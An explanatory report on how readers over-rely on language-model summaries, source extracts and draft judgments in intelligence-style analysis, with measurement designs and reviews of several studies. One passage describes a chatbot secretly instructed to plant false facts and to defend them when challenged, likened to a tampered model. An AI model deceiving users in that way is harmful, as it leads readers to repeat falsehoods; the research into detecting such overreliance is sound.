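# Automation bias toward language-model summaries and assessments in intelligence-style tasks

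## What does automation bias mean when the machine's output is text?

Automation bias is the habit of relying on a machine's output instead of checking for oneself, which leads people to adopt the machine's errors. The early evidence comes from aviation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) opens with a 1992 study of pilots who followed a faulty automated checklist, then discusses radiologists who read mammograms less accurately after a computer gave them wrong advice.

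The machines in those studies produced a checklist or a diagnosis. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, writes answers, summaries and arguments in ordinary prose. Intelligence agencies have begun giving these programs to the people who write their assessments. In April 2026 Michael Ellis, deputy director of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), said that AI "coworkers" inside the agency's software would help analysts draft key judgments and compare drafts against professional standards, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Ellis added that the software would not do the analysts' thinking for them. By then the CIA had used AI to write a report without human help, according to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026).

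Experiments are needed to find out whether analysts keep thinking when they have a fluent draft in front of them. Researchers must first decide what counts as accepting a wrong text and how to measure it.

### The analyst's task and its rules

Martin, in *ai and expertise*, describes intelligence as a delegation. Decision-makers cannot sit in on a foreign government's meetings or watch its missile sites, so they hand the watching, and the work of making sense of what comes in, to a service that can reduce their uncertainty. (Martin is the pen name of a counterintelligence analyst.)

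An invented case will show what the sense-making involves. A defence minister asks whether a neighbouring country will move its second armoured brigade to the border before the end of June. The analyst has four documents:

- A railway clerk reports that the railway has set aside flatcars for heavy equipment on 14 June. The clerk heard this from a dispatcher and has not seen the order.
- In an intercepted call, the brigade's fuel depot expects normal consumption through July.
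- A satellite image from 2 June shows the brigade's tanks in their usual park.
- In a newspaper interview, the neighbour's defence minister promises a summer exercise near the border.

The documents support different conclusions, but the analyst must still write a page that includes a probability and tell the minister how strong the grounds for it are.

In the United States, the main regulation on how analysts write that page is Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the separate agencies. McMahon (2024), in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI*, traces the directive to the faulty 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, after which Congress demanded common standards of analysis. The directive sets nine "tradecraft standards", and careless use of machine-written text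 is most likely to breach four of them.

Analysts must identify their sources and describe whatever affects the sources' credibility, such as age, access, motive or possible deception. They must separate the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments, and assess plausible alternative explanations. They must express uncertainty in a fixed vocabulary, in which "unlikely" means 20 to 45%, "likely" 55 to 80% and "very likely" 80 to 95%. They may not put the likelihood of an event in the same sentence as a level of confidence, which describes the basis for the judgment. In the invented case, the analyst might write that the brigade will likely move, and then, in a new sentence, that confidence is low because the only specific report is second-hand.

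A newer directive, ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), covers machine-made material. Under it, staff remain accountable for analysis they derive from AI and must be able to challenge and reject AI output. Agencies must tell recipients when AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security prevents it. MeriTalk's *ODNI unveils new open source data AI services guidelines* outlines a standard for citing AI-generated reports. The Cipher Brief's *case for analytic tradecraft reform*, an opinion piece, argues for also recording prompts and the reasons for choosing a model.

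All of this establishes who is responsible for an error, but not how often analysts catch one. A minister can see from a citation that a model was used, but can't tell whether anyone checked what it wrote. McMahon, a senior analyst in the US government, wanted Directive 203 amended so that analysts who use generative tools must rely on "their own, independent judgment", but acknowledged that it may become hard to separate what the tool suggests from what the analyst thinks.

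### Three kinds of machine text

Experimenters have studied three kinds of output. A summary condenses the documents. A source extract is a passage that the system pulls from a document and shows as the basis of its answer. A draft judgment is a conclusion, probability or recommendation that the model proposes for the analyst to adopt or change. With the four documents above, a model might produce these:

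| Kind of output | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Summary | "The railway will carry the brigade's tanks north on 14 June. The defence minister has announced an exercise near the border this summer." |
| Source extract | "The railway has set aside flatcars for heavy equipment on 14 June." (With a link to the clerk's report.) |
| Draft judgment | "The brigade will likely move to the border by the end of June. Confidence in this judgment is moderate." |

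Each is flawed. The clerk mentioned heavy equipment but not the brigade's tanks, so the documents don't support the first sentence of the summary. The extract is accurate word for word, but it stops just before the clerk admits to repeating hearsay. The draft judgment may turn out to be right, but its "moderate" confidence rests on one second-hand report, and the fuel depot appears nowhere.

In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, the intelligence staff of a US Air Force wing warn that a model can give different outputs for identical inputs and can invent a source. They add that nobody would trust a human analyst who behaved this way.

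### Commission and omission in prose

The standard definition comes from a 1998 study of pilots by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues. As Jovchevski and colleagues quote it, automation bias consists of the errors people make when they use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The errors come in two types. A commission error is accepting something false because it appears in the machine's output, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because a checklist called for it. An omission error is missing something true and relevant because the output did not include it, as when a pilot on autopilot fails to notice a drift in altitude because no alert sounded, even though the altimeter was in plain view.

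Prose gives an analyst more ways to make both omission and commission errors. The simplest is to repeat a false statement. For example, the analyst reads in the model's output that the railway will carry the brigade's tanks north and repeats it in the paper for the minister. This is a commission error, and anyone can find it by comparing the sentence with the clerk's report.

Reviewers will find it harder to notice that an analyst never opened a source. An analyst who works from the summary alone will not learn about the fuel depot, so the assessment will omit the best evidence against a move. Every sentence in the finished page could be accurate, and a reviewer who checked it line by line might find nothing to correct. The page would still fail Directive 203's standard on alternatives, because the analyst never considered whether the brigade is staying where it is.

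A dropped caveat can be counted as either an omission or a commission error. Suppose the analyst correctly writes that the railway has set aside flatcars, but leaves out that the clerk heard this from someone else. This is an omission error because the analyst missed a true and relevant fact that the machine did not show. But the sentence now presents hearsay as established fact, so a strict marker would call it false, which makes it a commission error. Experimenters have to choose a rule before they count, and two studies with different rules can report different rates for the same behaviour.

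McMahon gives a subtler case, also hypothetical. A surveillance team reports that the subject of an espionage inquiry drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and stopped at the side of the road. A model summarizes this by saying that the subject drove "evasively". That word is the model's judgment about why the subject drove like that, which the team did not report, and an analyst who copies it mistakes the judgment for a fact. If a later report establishes that someone else was driving, the analyst will need the original observations to reinterpret what happened, and won't have them if they kept only the word "evasively".

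None of this has a close parallel in the older research. An alarm sounds or stays silent, and an image cue (a machine's mark on a picture where it has detected a target) is right or wrong about that spot. A paragraph contains many claims, and a reader can accept some, soften others and ignore the rest. It also includes reasons to believe those claims, so an analyst who wants a reason to agree will find one. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, describes machine analysis with coherent explanations, confident language and structured arguments that mimic human reasoning.

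### When acceptance counts as bias

Jovchevski and colleagues count accepting a machine's false statement as automation bias only when information that contradicts it is available to the user. A pilot who follows a navigation instruction despite contrary instrument readings shows the bias, but a pilot who has no contrary reading has simply received bad information. To test for the bias with text, an experiment therefore has to give readers the source documents. If they get only a false summary, the experiment measures how far they believe it, and researchers can't distinguish bias from reasonable trust in a tool that is usually right.

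The same paper also excludes errors by people whose unreasonable workload left them no chance to verify anything. This exclusion makes sense for assigning blame, but less sense for an agency that wants to know how many false sentences reach the minister, because an analyst who has no time to check the sources passes on as many as one who doesn't bother to.

Jovchevski and colleagues divide the remaining cases into weak automation bias, where users never consult the contrary evidence, and strong automation bias, where they know of it and follow the machine anyway. In the invented case, a user shows the weak form by leaving the clerk's report unopened. A user shows the strong form by reading in the report that the clerk had only heard the news from a dispatcher, and still keeping the model's wording. A log of clicks would reveal the weak form, but in the strong form it would show that the user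 opened the report, which looks like diligence.

One explanation of automation bias is that people accept the machine's answer to save the effort of searching for themselves. A competing explanation is that they trust the machine more than its record warrants. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reviews research on general-purpose AI with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries, describes a randomised experiment that supports both. In it, 2,784 participants annotated material using suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort or when they held more favourable attitudes toward AI. Annotation is a much smaller task than weighing four conflicting reports, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large the effect would be among analysts. Bengio and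 colleagues conclude that the size and persistence of the bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how far users must account for their decisions.

Older research also gives some reason to expect automation bias to differ among the three kinds of text. According to a 2010 review that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, bias tends to be greater when an aid recommends a specific action than when it only supports the user's analysis. If that carries over to prose, a draft judgment should be riskier than a source extract. The review predates language models, so this is only a prediction.

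### How experimenters count

In another invented example, 40 readers each receive source documents and a model's text containing two false statements and eight true ones, then answer questions about the case. A control group of 40 readers answers the same questions using only the documents. In total, the readers with the model's text repeat a false statement 36 times and reject a true one 32 times. The same false claims appear 8 times in the control group's answers, because people misread a document or already hold a mistaken belief.

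| Measure | Formula | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | False statements that readers repeat ÷ false statements they saw | 36 ÷ 80 = 45% |
| Rate in the control group | Same false claims in control answers ÷ chances to make them | 8 ÷ 80 = 10% |
| Difference from control | Acceptance rate − rate in the control group | 45% − 10% = 35 points |
| Underreliance | True statements that readers reject or needlessly correct ÷ true statements they saw | 32 ÷ 320 = 10% |

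The 35-point difference is a better measure of automation bias than the 45% acceptance rate, because some of those 36 errors would have happened without any model. If the wrong claims were ones that people often believe anyway, and the control group had made the same mistakes 32 times in 80, or 40%, the acceptance rate would still be 45%, but the model would account for only 5 points of it.

In the 1992 study of pilots, an automated checklist wrongly advised them to shut down the engine that was not burning during a simulated engine fire, and 75% did. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 25% made the same mistake with a traditional checklist. Subtracting that 25% leaves about 50 percentage points attributable to automation, which is a large effect, though smaller than the 75% suggests.

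Underreliance should be reported with the acceptance rate because either is easy to improve alone. A reader who rejects everything has an acceptance rate of zero but is useless, while one who copies everything has zero underreliance but an acceptance rate of 100%. The invented readers kept 90% of the true statements and 45% of the false ones, so they could tell truth from error to some extent, but not well enough. Many studies of automation bias leave out underreliance. Jovchevski and colleagues note that work attributing the bias to overtrust has rarely mentioned the opposite tendency, and that separate research on "algorithm aversion" has documented people who override a program after seeing it err, even where it outperforms them.

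The sample of 40 readers is also small. If all 80 answers were independent, the 95% margin of error around the 35 points would be about 13 points either way. But each reader gives two answers, and one who trusts the machine the first time will tend to trust it the second. In the extreme case, where every reader does the same thing twice, the margin grows to about 18 points. The 35-point effect is still larger than that, but an effect of 10 or 15 points in a study of this size would not be.

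None of these rates measures omissions. To measure them, the experimenter has to deliberately leave a relevant fact out of the model's text, keep it in the documents, and compare how many readers miss it with and without the model.

Some experiments ask for an answer first, then show the model's, then ask again. The measure is the switching rate:

*Switching rate = first answers that readers change to the model's answer ÷ first answers that differed from the model's*

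It matters whether readers switch from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Suppose 100 readers initially disagree with the model (these numbers are also invented). Of the 60 who were right, 18 (30%) switch to the model's wrong answer. Of the 40 who were wrong, 26 (65%) switch to its right answer. The pooled switching rate of 44% combines harmful switches with helpful ones, and only the 30% bears on automation bias. Even that figure needs a control group, since some people change their minds on a second look without any advice. The design also makes everyone think before they see the machine's answer. An analyst who opens a folder and finds a summary on top hasn't had that step, so switching rates may well understate automation bias in practice.

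### When neither answer is wrong

All of the measures so far need a right answer, but much of an analyst's work has none, or none that anyone can know at the time. For example, a good analyst could defend using the next satellite pass to cover either the rail yard or the fuel depot. If the model recommends the rail yard and 66% of readers choose it, the model may have influenced them, or most people may have picked the rail yard anyway.

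The way around this is to assign the model's preference at random. For each reader the experimenter secretly sets the model to favour one option, called its lean, and then compares the two groups:

*Effect of the lean = share choosing A when the model leans to A − share choosing A when the model leans to B*

Suppose 100 readers, again invented, are randomly split into two groups of 50. With a model that leans to the rail yard, 33 choose the rail yard (66%). With a model that leans to the depot, 21 do (42%). Because the groups were assigned at random, the 24-point gap is due to the model's lean, give or take sampling error. The simple agreement rate makes this effect harder to see. Thirty-three readers in the first group and 29 in the second sided with their model, for an overall agreement rate of 62%. If the models had no influence, the expected rate would be 50% regardless of what people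 prefer, because readers who like the rail yard would agree with the model in one group and disagree with it in the other. Agreement is therefore only 12 points higher than expected, half the 24-point gap between the groups.

People can also keep leaning toward the model's view after the task ends. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which people wrote with the help of a chatbot. Both the opinions in their texts and their own opinions moved toward those in the chatbot's suggestions. To detect a change in people's own opinions, an experimenter would need to ask readers afterwards what they believe, as well as recording their final choice.

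Nobody in the satellite example has made a mistake, and a reviewer who checked the 100 answers for accuracy would pass them all. But when a whole office uses the same model and it leans toward one answer, analysts who would have split between the rail yard and the depot move toward the same choice. A colleague's second opinion then becomes less useful.

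## What happened when soldiers and analysts worked with model summaries and source extracts?

The most direct test of these tools on an intelligence problem took place at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, which belongs to the German armed forces. In *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Military Intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2024) gave two groups of soldiers the same task, one with a language-model tool and the other with a keyword search. The journal version, published under the same title (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2025), gives more detail about the participants.

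The tool, deepCOM, is a demonstrator from the German start-up Aleph Alpha, where one of the four authors works. A user types a question and gets a short answer and the passage it is based on. deepCOM also summarizes each article and labels the people, places and dates in it. The control group used the same screen with these functions switched off. They had a keyword search instead of the question box, and the first words of each paragraph instead of a summary.

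The participants were 29 active-duty soldiers aged 20 to 33, all students on a master's course in intelligence and security studies. Fourteen were randomly assigned to the deepCOM group and 15 to the control group. Their scenario began on 7 April 2017, days after a gas attack killed at least 86 people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. They had to write a briefing for a commander using 50 news texts. About a third of the texts were useful, another third mentioned the attack in passing, and the rest were distractors that contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas".

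The soldiers had 25 minutes to answer 21 questions in their own words, citing at least one source for each answer. They then had 5 minutes to rate the likelihood of 19 statements and their confidence in each rating. Seven experienced military analysts did the same task with the keyword search and no time limit, taking 3 hours and 49 minutes on average. Their answers became the marking scheme, so a high score means agreement with the seven analysts.

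### More facts in 25 minutes

The soldiers with deepCOM scored 18.2 points on average, against 11.5 in the control group. Because the groups were small, the 95% margin around the gap is about 5 points either way, so the tool very probably helped, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The gain was also uneven. In the table, p is the probability of a gap at least this large if the tool made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

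| Questions about | deepCOM | Keyword search | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place, time and who controlled the area | 3.57 | 2.47 | 0.002 |
| Evidence for and against a gas release; which chemicals | 2.50 | 2.20 | 0.365 |
| Casualties and damage | 3.57 | 2.13 | under 0.001 |
| Whom Germany, the US and Russia blamed | 2.14 | 1.40 | 0.061 |
| The rival accounts of how the gas escaped | 1.71 | 1.00 | 0.219 |
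| The US air strike that followed | 3.21 | 1.40 | 0.053 |
| German, Syrian and Russian reactions to the strike | 1.50 | 0.87 | 0.378 |
| All 21 questions | 18.21 | 11.47 | 0.007 |

The gains were clearest on questions that can be answered in a few words, such as who controlled the area ("insurgents"). There was no clear gain on questions that called for an argument, and Nitzl and colleagues conclude that the benefit shrinks as the information gets more complex and ambiguous. These scores are weak evidence for that conclusion, though it may well be right. The deepCOM group averaged higher in every row, and 29 people are too few to tell a modest gain from none. Both groups also left more undone toward the end of the 25 minutes, and two of the three rows with no clear gain come from the second half of the list.

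The advantage was smaller on the probability ratings. The deepCOM group's ratings were on average 0.85 from the experts' mean rating, compared with 1.04 for the control group (p = 0.047), or about 18% closer. Most of this improvement came from statements about which gas was involved and what the United States meant by its air strike. The two groups were about equally far from the experts on the central dispute, which was whether Syrian aircraft dropped the gas or hit a rebel store of it with ordinary bombs.

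DeepCOM made no measurable difference to confidence (p = 0.64). Both groups were less confident than the experts, averaging 2.02 on a three-point scale against the experts' 2.38. These ratings don't rule out that the soldiers overtrusted deepCOM. The question asked how confident they were given the quality of the information available, which is mostly about the news articles, and someone can copy a wrong answer and still report low confidence in it.

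The study's time comparison doesn't show whether deepCOM saves time, because a timer cut off both the deepCOM group and the control group after 30 minutes. Nitzl and colleagues infer a "massive time saving" by comparing the deepCOM group's 30 minutes with the experts' 3 hours and 49 minutes, though the journal version softens this claim.

### Two questions whose answer was nothing

Two of the 21 questions were traps, with "none" and "nothing" as the right answers. The first asked which other nations took part in the US air strike on the Syrian airfield at Al Shayrat. The second asked what pointed to a conventional explosion without any release of poison gas. deepCOM's search answered both wrongly. Nitzl and colleagues explain that the model always finds some passage that could answer the question.

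An accurate source extract can also mislead in this way. Suppose an article lists the governments that welcomed the air strike, and the search returns that list to someone who asked which nations joined it. The quotation is genuine and the link works, so the reader has to notice that welcoming a strike is different from taking part in it, or read enough of the other articles to realize that no other nation took part. The correct answer, "none", was also awkward to give, because the soldiers had to cite a source for every answer and it is hard to cite one for "none".

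Neither version of the study reports how many of the 14 soldiers repeated the tool's wrong answers. If the charts number the questions in the order of the published list, the trap questions are items 5 and 17, and the deepCOM group averaged higher than the control group on both. (It averaged lower only on item 19.) So the tool probably didn't mislead everyone who used it.

But the average score doesn't show how often soldiers accepted the model's errors. A soldier who never reached item 17 presumably scored zero, the same as one who named three coalition partners that did not exist. The control group worked more slowly and may have left more blanks, so the deepCOM group could have made more commission errors and still had a higher average score.

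The published experiment measured the tool's benefit but not how often soldiers accepted its errors, which would have been easy to count. Fourteen soldiers each faced two wrong answers from the tool, giving them 28 chances to repeat one, and the control group had 30 chances to make the same mistakes unaided. The count would have given only a rough first estimate, since a rate of 50% from 28 chances has a margin of error of about 19 points either way. The journal article comes with supplementary data, so someone could still do the count if the files include the soldiers' written answers.

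The study also did not measure omissions, though one published example illustrates the problem. deepCOM shortened articles mainly by cutting parts of sentences, because summaries in the model's own words had tended to include material from its training data. The original sentence in the example reports that at around 7 on Tuesday morning an air strike on a small rebel-held town in northwestern Syria released an unidentified gas. The summary keeps the strike, the town's name and the gas but omits the time and the rebels. The first three questions covered both omitted details. The soldiers still did well on those questions, presumably because they found the answers through the search or by opening the articles.

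Soldiers did notice some of the tool's errors. Three had planned to use deepCOM's labels to find relevant texts but gave up, for example because it had labelled people as places. That kind of mistake is much easier to see than a wrong answer with a real quotation underneath it.

### What light editing can mean

deepCOM waits for a question, whereas SmartBook hands the analyst a finished draft. Reddy, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *SMARTBOOK*, built it to write situation reports from news coverage and tested it mainly on the war in Ukraine. The software sorts articles into events and has a language model think up strategic questions about each event. For each question it then picks the five most relevant passages, from which a model writes a summary with citations.

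Ten military personnel with one to ten years' experience writing intelligence reports tried SmartBook and gave interviews, as did two people from Canadian government boards. Eight of the ten found the information accurate and reliable. They checked the sources thoroughly at first, but less as they got used to SmartBook. Three of them felt no need to do further research before trusting it, while another three felt they should.

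The editing figures come from one senior analyst with a decade of experience, who revised 94 randomly selected summaries until they met professional standards. The analyst left 15% of them untouched. Insertions came to 49.6% and deletions to 2.3%. In the example that Reddy and colleagues print, the analyst kept both of the model's sentences about Russian "kamikaze" drones and added four more. One of the model's sentences is a draft judgment, since it states that the use of drones "likely signals a paradigm shift" in Russian tactics. Directive 203 gives "likely" a fixed meaning, and the analyst left the model's use of the word unchanged.

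Reddy and colleagues take the small share of deletions (2.3%) as evidence that SmartBook gives analysts a good foundation, but that figure fits two explanations. The drafts may have been accurate but thin, in which case adding to them was the right thing to do. Or the analyst may have noticed what was missing and accepted the rest without checking it.

Some other results favour the kinder interpretation. The same analyst also sorted the summaries' errors into types, with the extracted passages alongside. Missing information was by far the most common fault, affecting more than half. The analyst marked 18.6% as inaccurate, though it is unclear whether that is a share of all 94 summaries or only of those that needed edits. A factual correction can be as short as one name or number, so a careful editor could have fixed all of these and still deleted very little. But Reddy and colleagues don't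 report whether the edited versions still contained the inaccuracies. The figures would be the same if the analyst had spotted some of them only when asked to look for errors.

In a less encouraging automated check, a separate program rated 69.2% of the sentences in SmartBook's summaries as fully supported by the passages they cited. Such programs make mistakes, and a sentence without full support can still be true. But if roughly three in ten sentences did go beyond their sources, an editor who compared each one with its citation would probably have cut or reworded more.

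One of the sample summaries contains a mistake that a reader could miss. It describes a Russian missile strike on the city of Dnipro and lists "a 15-year old girl, Kyrylo Tymoshenko" among the dead. Tymoshenko was a man and the deputy head of Ukraine's presidential office. The model seems to have merged the victim with the official who announced the death. Reddy and colleagues use the summary to illustrate relevant and irrelevant information and don't mention the mistake in their caption.

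An experimenter needs to know which sentences in a draft are false before analysts edit it to tell whether they are checking it. Suppose analysts receive some drafts with known errors and some without. If they correct most of the errors and leave the clean drafts alone, light editing is a sign of a good draft. If they edit both kinds equally lightly, they are not checking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) uses this design, with errors inserted into some writing tasks and not others. A log of which sources the analysts opened would also help, because errors from overreliance are hard to trace in a finished text (*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, 2026). The experiment would also need more than one analyst, since the habits of one, however senior, can't represent the profession.

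Reddy and colleagues are too generous when they also suggest that the missing information has a good side because it shows that the system doesn't overreach. The analyst's classification counted a summary as incomplete when it left out something important from the passages that SmartBook had extracted. If SmartBook never picked the one article that contradicted all the others, the classification would not show it. An intelligence service should worry most about this kind of omission, and an analyst working from the draft would have no reason to suspect it.

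### Why the preferred summary can still be wrong

In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) had 18 Google security analysts report how often they had to correct the facts in a model's drafts. Twelve had more than ten years' experience. The participants investigate malware, phishing and stolen credentials and are not intelligence analysts, but their work has a lot in common with intelligence reporting. They read a file of notes, some of them outdated or contradictory, and write a short account for people who have to rely on it. The study used 50 real cases from 2022 and 2023, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote the summaries.

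In the first stage, 15 analysts compared the model's summaries with those that colleagues had written when the cases were live. They preferred the human version in 128 of 211 comparisons (61%). They complained of missing details in the model's version in 35% of comparisons and of factual inaccuracies in 42%, although its instructions had told it to stick to facts. One summary implied that security software had blocked some malware before it could run, when the first stage had in fact run. Complaints about facts in the human summaries were much rarer, at 4%. (In one of these the analyst apparently took the human text for the machine's and accused it of "hallucinations".)

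The analysts then edited 75 of the model's drafts. They reported making at least one factual correction in 59% of them, and the median edit changed 27% of the draft. This is good evidence that they were checking the drafts, but it doesn't show how many errors they missed.

Finally, two analysts who had not taken part in the earlier stages compared each of the 75 edited drafts with the original human summary. They preferred the edited draft in 116 of 150 comparisons (77%), preferred the human summary in 17 and rated the two about equal in 17. Both analysts reviewed the cases themselves, so they could have spotted errors, and they probably would not have preferred the edited drafts so often if those had been full of errors. But Kramer and colleagues did not count the errors that remained.

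The first stage shows that analysts' preferences can be a poor guide to accuracy. Analysts found factual problems in the model's summaries about equally often for cryptocurrency-mining cases (42%) and malware cases (40%), but they preferred the model's version in 51% of the mining comparisons and only 21% of the malware ones. Missing details probably explain much of the difference, since analysts complained of them in 26% of the mining comparisons and 62% of the malware ones. Readers choosing between two summaries weigh completeness, readability and length as well as truth, so they can easily prefer a full account with one false sentence to a curt one with no errors.

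The edited drafts also had the advantage of being longer, with a median of 345 characters against 264 for the originals. Kramer and colleagues acknowledge that participants produced the edited drafts in a paid experiment, while the originals were written by people dealing with live incidents. In the second stage, the same participants also wrote 67 summaries from a blank page under the same conditions. It would have been fairer for the judges to compare the edited drafts with those.

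The editors were less impressed than the judges. Of the 13 who answered a survey, five thought they produced better summaries with a draft, five thought they did better from scratch and three saw no difference. Kramer and colleagues suggest that the editors may have overestimated how common or serious the errors were. The judges may also have missed some errors. One analyst valued writing the summary because it "forces me to zoom out of the details of a case" and confirm that the investigation had answered its original questions. Someone who starts from a finished draft can skip that step, and a preference score wouldn't measure that loss.

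Google may already have the data to calculate an acceptance rate. Both stages used the same 50 cases, and the analysts in the first stage explained in writing what was wrong with the model's summaries. If the drafts in the second stage were those same summaries, someone with access to the files could check whether each error named in the first stage remained after editing.

### Trials with serving analysts

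A programme from the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, might eventually supply better figures. Its announcement, *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* (2023), describes the case of Curveball, the code name of a fabricator who supplied nearly all the agencies' information on Iraq's alleged mobile biological weapons facilities. The agencies discounted or ignored evidence that contradicted him.

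REASON reverses SmartBook's order of work by having the analyst draft the report first. The software then suggests evidence the analyst hasn't considered, including contrary evidence, and comments on the reasoning. IARPA's *REASON* page compares it to a grammar checker. In the invented case of the armoured brigade, a good suggestion would be to read the intercepted call from the fuel depot. Since the analyst has already formed a view, the software has less chance to supply the whole argument.

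IARPA planned to run the programme for nearly four years and have an independent team test the software. According to GovConWire's *IARPA, Army Issue BAA on Intelligence Analysis Report Program* (2023), each of three phases would include several rounds of about 20 test problems, and each problem would pair a draft report with a question. IARPA's page lists no results, and none seem to have appeared elsewhere.

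Even good results might not show whether analysts accept the software's errors. IARPA says the tests are meant to ensure that the software helps analysts discover valuable evidence, identify strengths and weaknesses in reasoning and write better reports. Like the deepCOM scores, these are measures of benefit. To measure acceptance of error, the testers would have to include some bad suggestions and count how many analysts accepted them. With a tool like this, an analyst might make a commission error by weakening a sound judgment after the software raised a plausible but mistaken objection.

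No published trial with serving intelligence analysts appears to report how often they accept errors in a model's summaries or source extracts, and the deepCOM, SmartBook and Google studies don't either. The agencies are not waiting for such figures. In September 2026 the National Security Agency's cybersecurity chief said that AI would let analysts do in much less time what now takes days or weeks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*).

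## How often do readers accept errors planted in a model's text?

Some researchers have planted known errors in a model's text and counted how many of the errors readers repeat. Most participants in these experiments have been students and paid online volunteers. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Chang Liu, Qinyi Zhou and colleagues asked people to summarize an article with help from a chatbot that got some of the article's facts wrong. This task is much simpler than an intelligence assessment, but both require a reader to write something using a source and a model's account of it.

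### Eleven false statements about sneezing

Liu and colleagues recruited 77 people from two universities, with an average age of 22, and paid them $25 for about an hour and a half. Participants worked online, with the task and a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4 side by side on the screen. They did three tasks with the chatbot and had 15 minutes for each.

| Task | False material from the chatbot | What participants could check it against |
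|---|---|---|
| Rank 15 items by their importance for survival on the moon or in a desert | A wrong ranking, with reasons | Their own common sense |
| Summarize a 700-word science article about sneezing | 11 altered details | The article |
| Plan a trip to Copenhagen | 20 wrong facts, such as admission prices | A search engine |

For the summarizing task, the experimenters used hidden instructions to make the chatbot change eleven details from the article. They chose changes that a reader would need some thought to catch. One, for example, replaced the particulates that sneezing flushes out with cells.

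The hidden instructions also required the chatbot to stick to its errors if a participant challenged them. In the ranking task, it also had to give reasons, such as the claim that matches are crucial on the moon because oxygen is limited. The chatbot ranked matches third of the 15 items, while experts rank them last. For surviving in the desert, it ranked two litres of strong alcohol first, while experts rank it fourteenth.

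Liu and colleagues defend this set-up on the grounds that real models often stick to a wrong answer. But real models also admit mistakes sometimes, and this one had orders not to. It behaved more like a model that someone has tampered with than one that is merely unreliable, so the results are a better guide to planted content than to everyday errors. (An adversary who can't reach a model's instructions may still be able to plant falsehoods in the documents it reads.)

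### What the scores count

For the article and the trip, each participant's score is a fraction:

*Score = planted errors in the participant's answer ÷ all planted errors*

Someone who repeated four of the eleven false details would score 36%. This is close to an acceptance rate, but the eleven may include errors the participant never saw. The chatbot gave its false facts about Copenhagen only when the topic came up, so a participant who didn't ask about the museum wouldn't have seen its wrong price. Summaries also have to omit details, and a participant who cut the sentence about flushing to save words would score the same as one who checked the article and corrected the sentence. Both problems lower the scores, which probably understate how often people accept an error they have read.

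GPT-4 did the counting in the trip-planning task, which may have added mistakes. Liu and colleagues themselves call it a "logical paradox" to have an error-prone model judge whether a final answer is correct.

The ranking task needed a different measure. Each participant did it twice, once with the chatbot and once without, facing the moon in one round and the desert in the other. The experimenters worked out how many places, on average, each ranking was from the experts' ranking, then subtracted:

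*Harm = average error with the chatbot − average error without it*

They then rescaled the results so that the least harmed participant scored 0 and the most harmed scored 1. In an invented example, the least harmed participant's ranking improves by one place with the chatbot and the most harmed participant's gets worse by four. Someone whose ranking gets worse by two places then scores 0.6, and someone whose ranking gets neither better nor worse scores 0.2. A score of 0.6 therefore doesn't mean that the participant accepted 60% of the errors.

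Liu and colleagues publish histograms of the scores for all three tasks but no averages, so the study gives no overall acceptance rate. Someone could calculate the averages from the data they released.

The clearest result comes from the ranking task, the only one that participants also did without the chatbot. Their rankings for both the moon and the desert were significantly worse with the chatbot than without it. Common sense would have been more accurate on some items. In a pilot study, 54 people ranked matches about eleventh for the moon, much closer to the experts' answer than the chatbot's third place. But the experimenters had told participants to use the chatbot, which gave them reason to assume it worked, and had warned that they might pay less to anyone who didn't take the experiment seriously.

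The summarizing task is a fairer test of automation bias because the correct version was on the same screen. Most people can read 700 words in about three minutes, so participants had time to check at least some of the details. Few people would change "particulates" to "cells" on their own, which suggests that the error rate without the model's text would be low, but there was no control group to measure it.

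### How careful and careless readers worked

A browser extension recorded participants' clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pasting. Liu and colleagues cut these logs into stretches of 10 to 60 seconds, used software to group similar stretches, and checked which groups were associated with high or low scores. Of the 54 groups that held up in separate test data, 18 were associated with scores, compared with about three expected by chance at the usual 5% threshold. The evidence is weaker than this comparison makes it look, because the stretches overlap heavily and one person's habit can be counted many times.

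When summarizing the article, some participants with low scores scrolled through the task page before turning to the chatbot, a pattern that never appeared in the high-scoring groups. One low scorer said they started with "an idea in mind of what I wanted to say" and modified the chatbot's text to fit. Low scorers also clicked into particular places and rewrote the text there, while high scorers scrolled quickly to an obvious spot and pasted in a long block. One high scorer gave the chatbot's summary a "rough review" and found it "basically consistent with the article", which may well have been true, since eleven altered details can leave an article's gist intact.

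The other two tasks showed similar differences. In the ranking task, high scorers switched between the chatbot and their answer three or four times in ten seconds, apparently copying one position at a time. Low scorers read the chatbot's reply and then ranked the items themselves. In the trip-planning task, high scorers pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, and did not edit them. Low scorers pasted one to three times and sometimes revised the text.

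Some of these findings are close to circular, because anyone who pastes a paragraph without editing it also pastes its errors. Reading the task first is more informative because it happens before the chatbot has supplied anything false. But people who read first may be more motivated or better informed, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. An experiment could test whether reading first prevents errors by making some people do it, as studies of prompts that encourage checking have tried to do.

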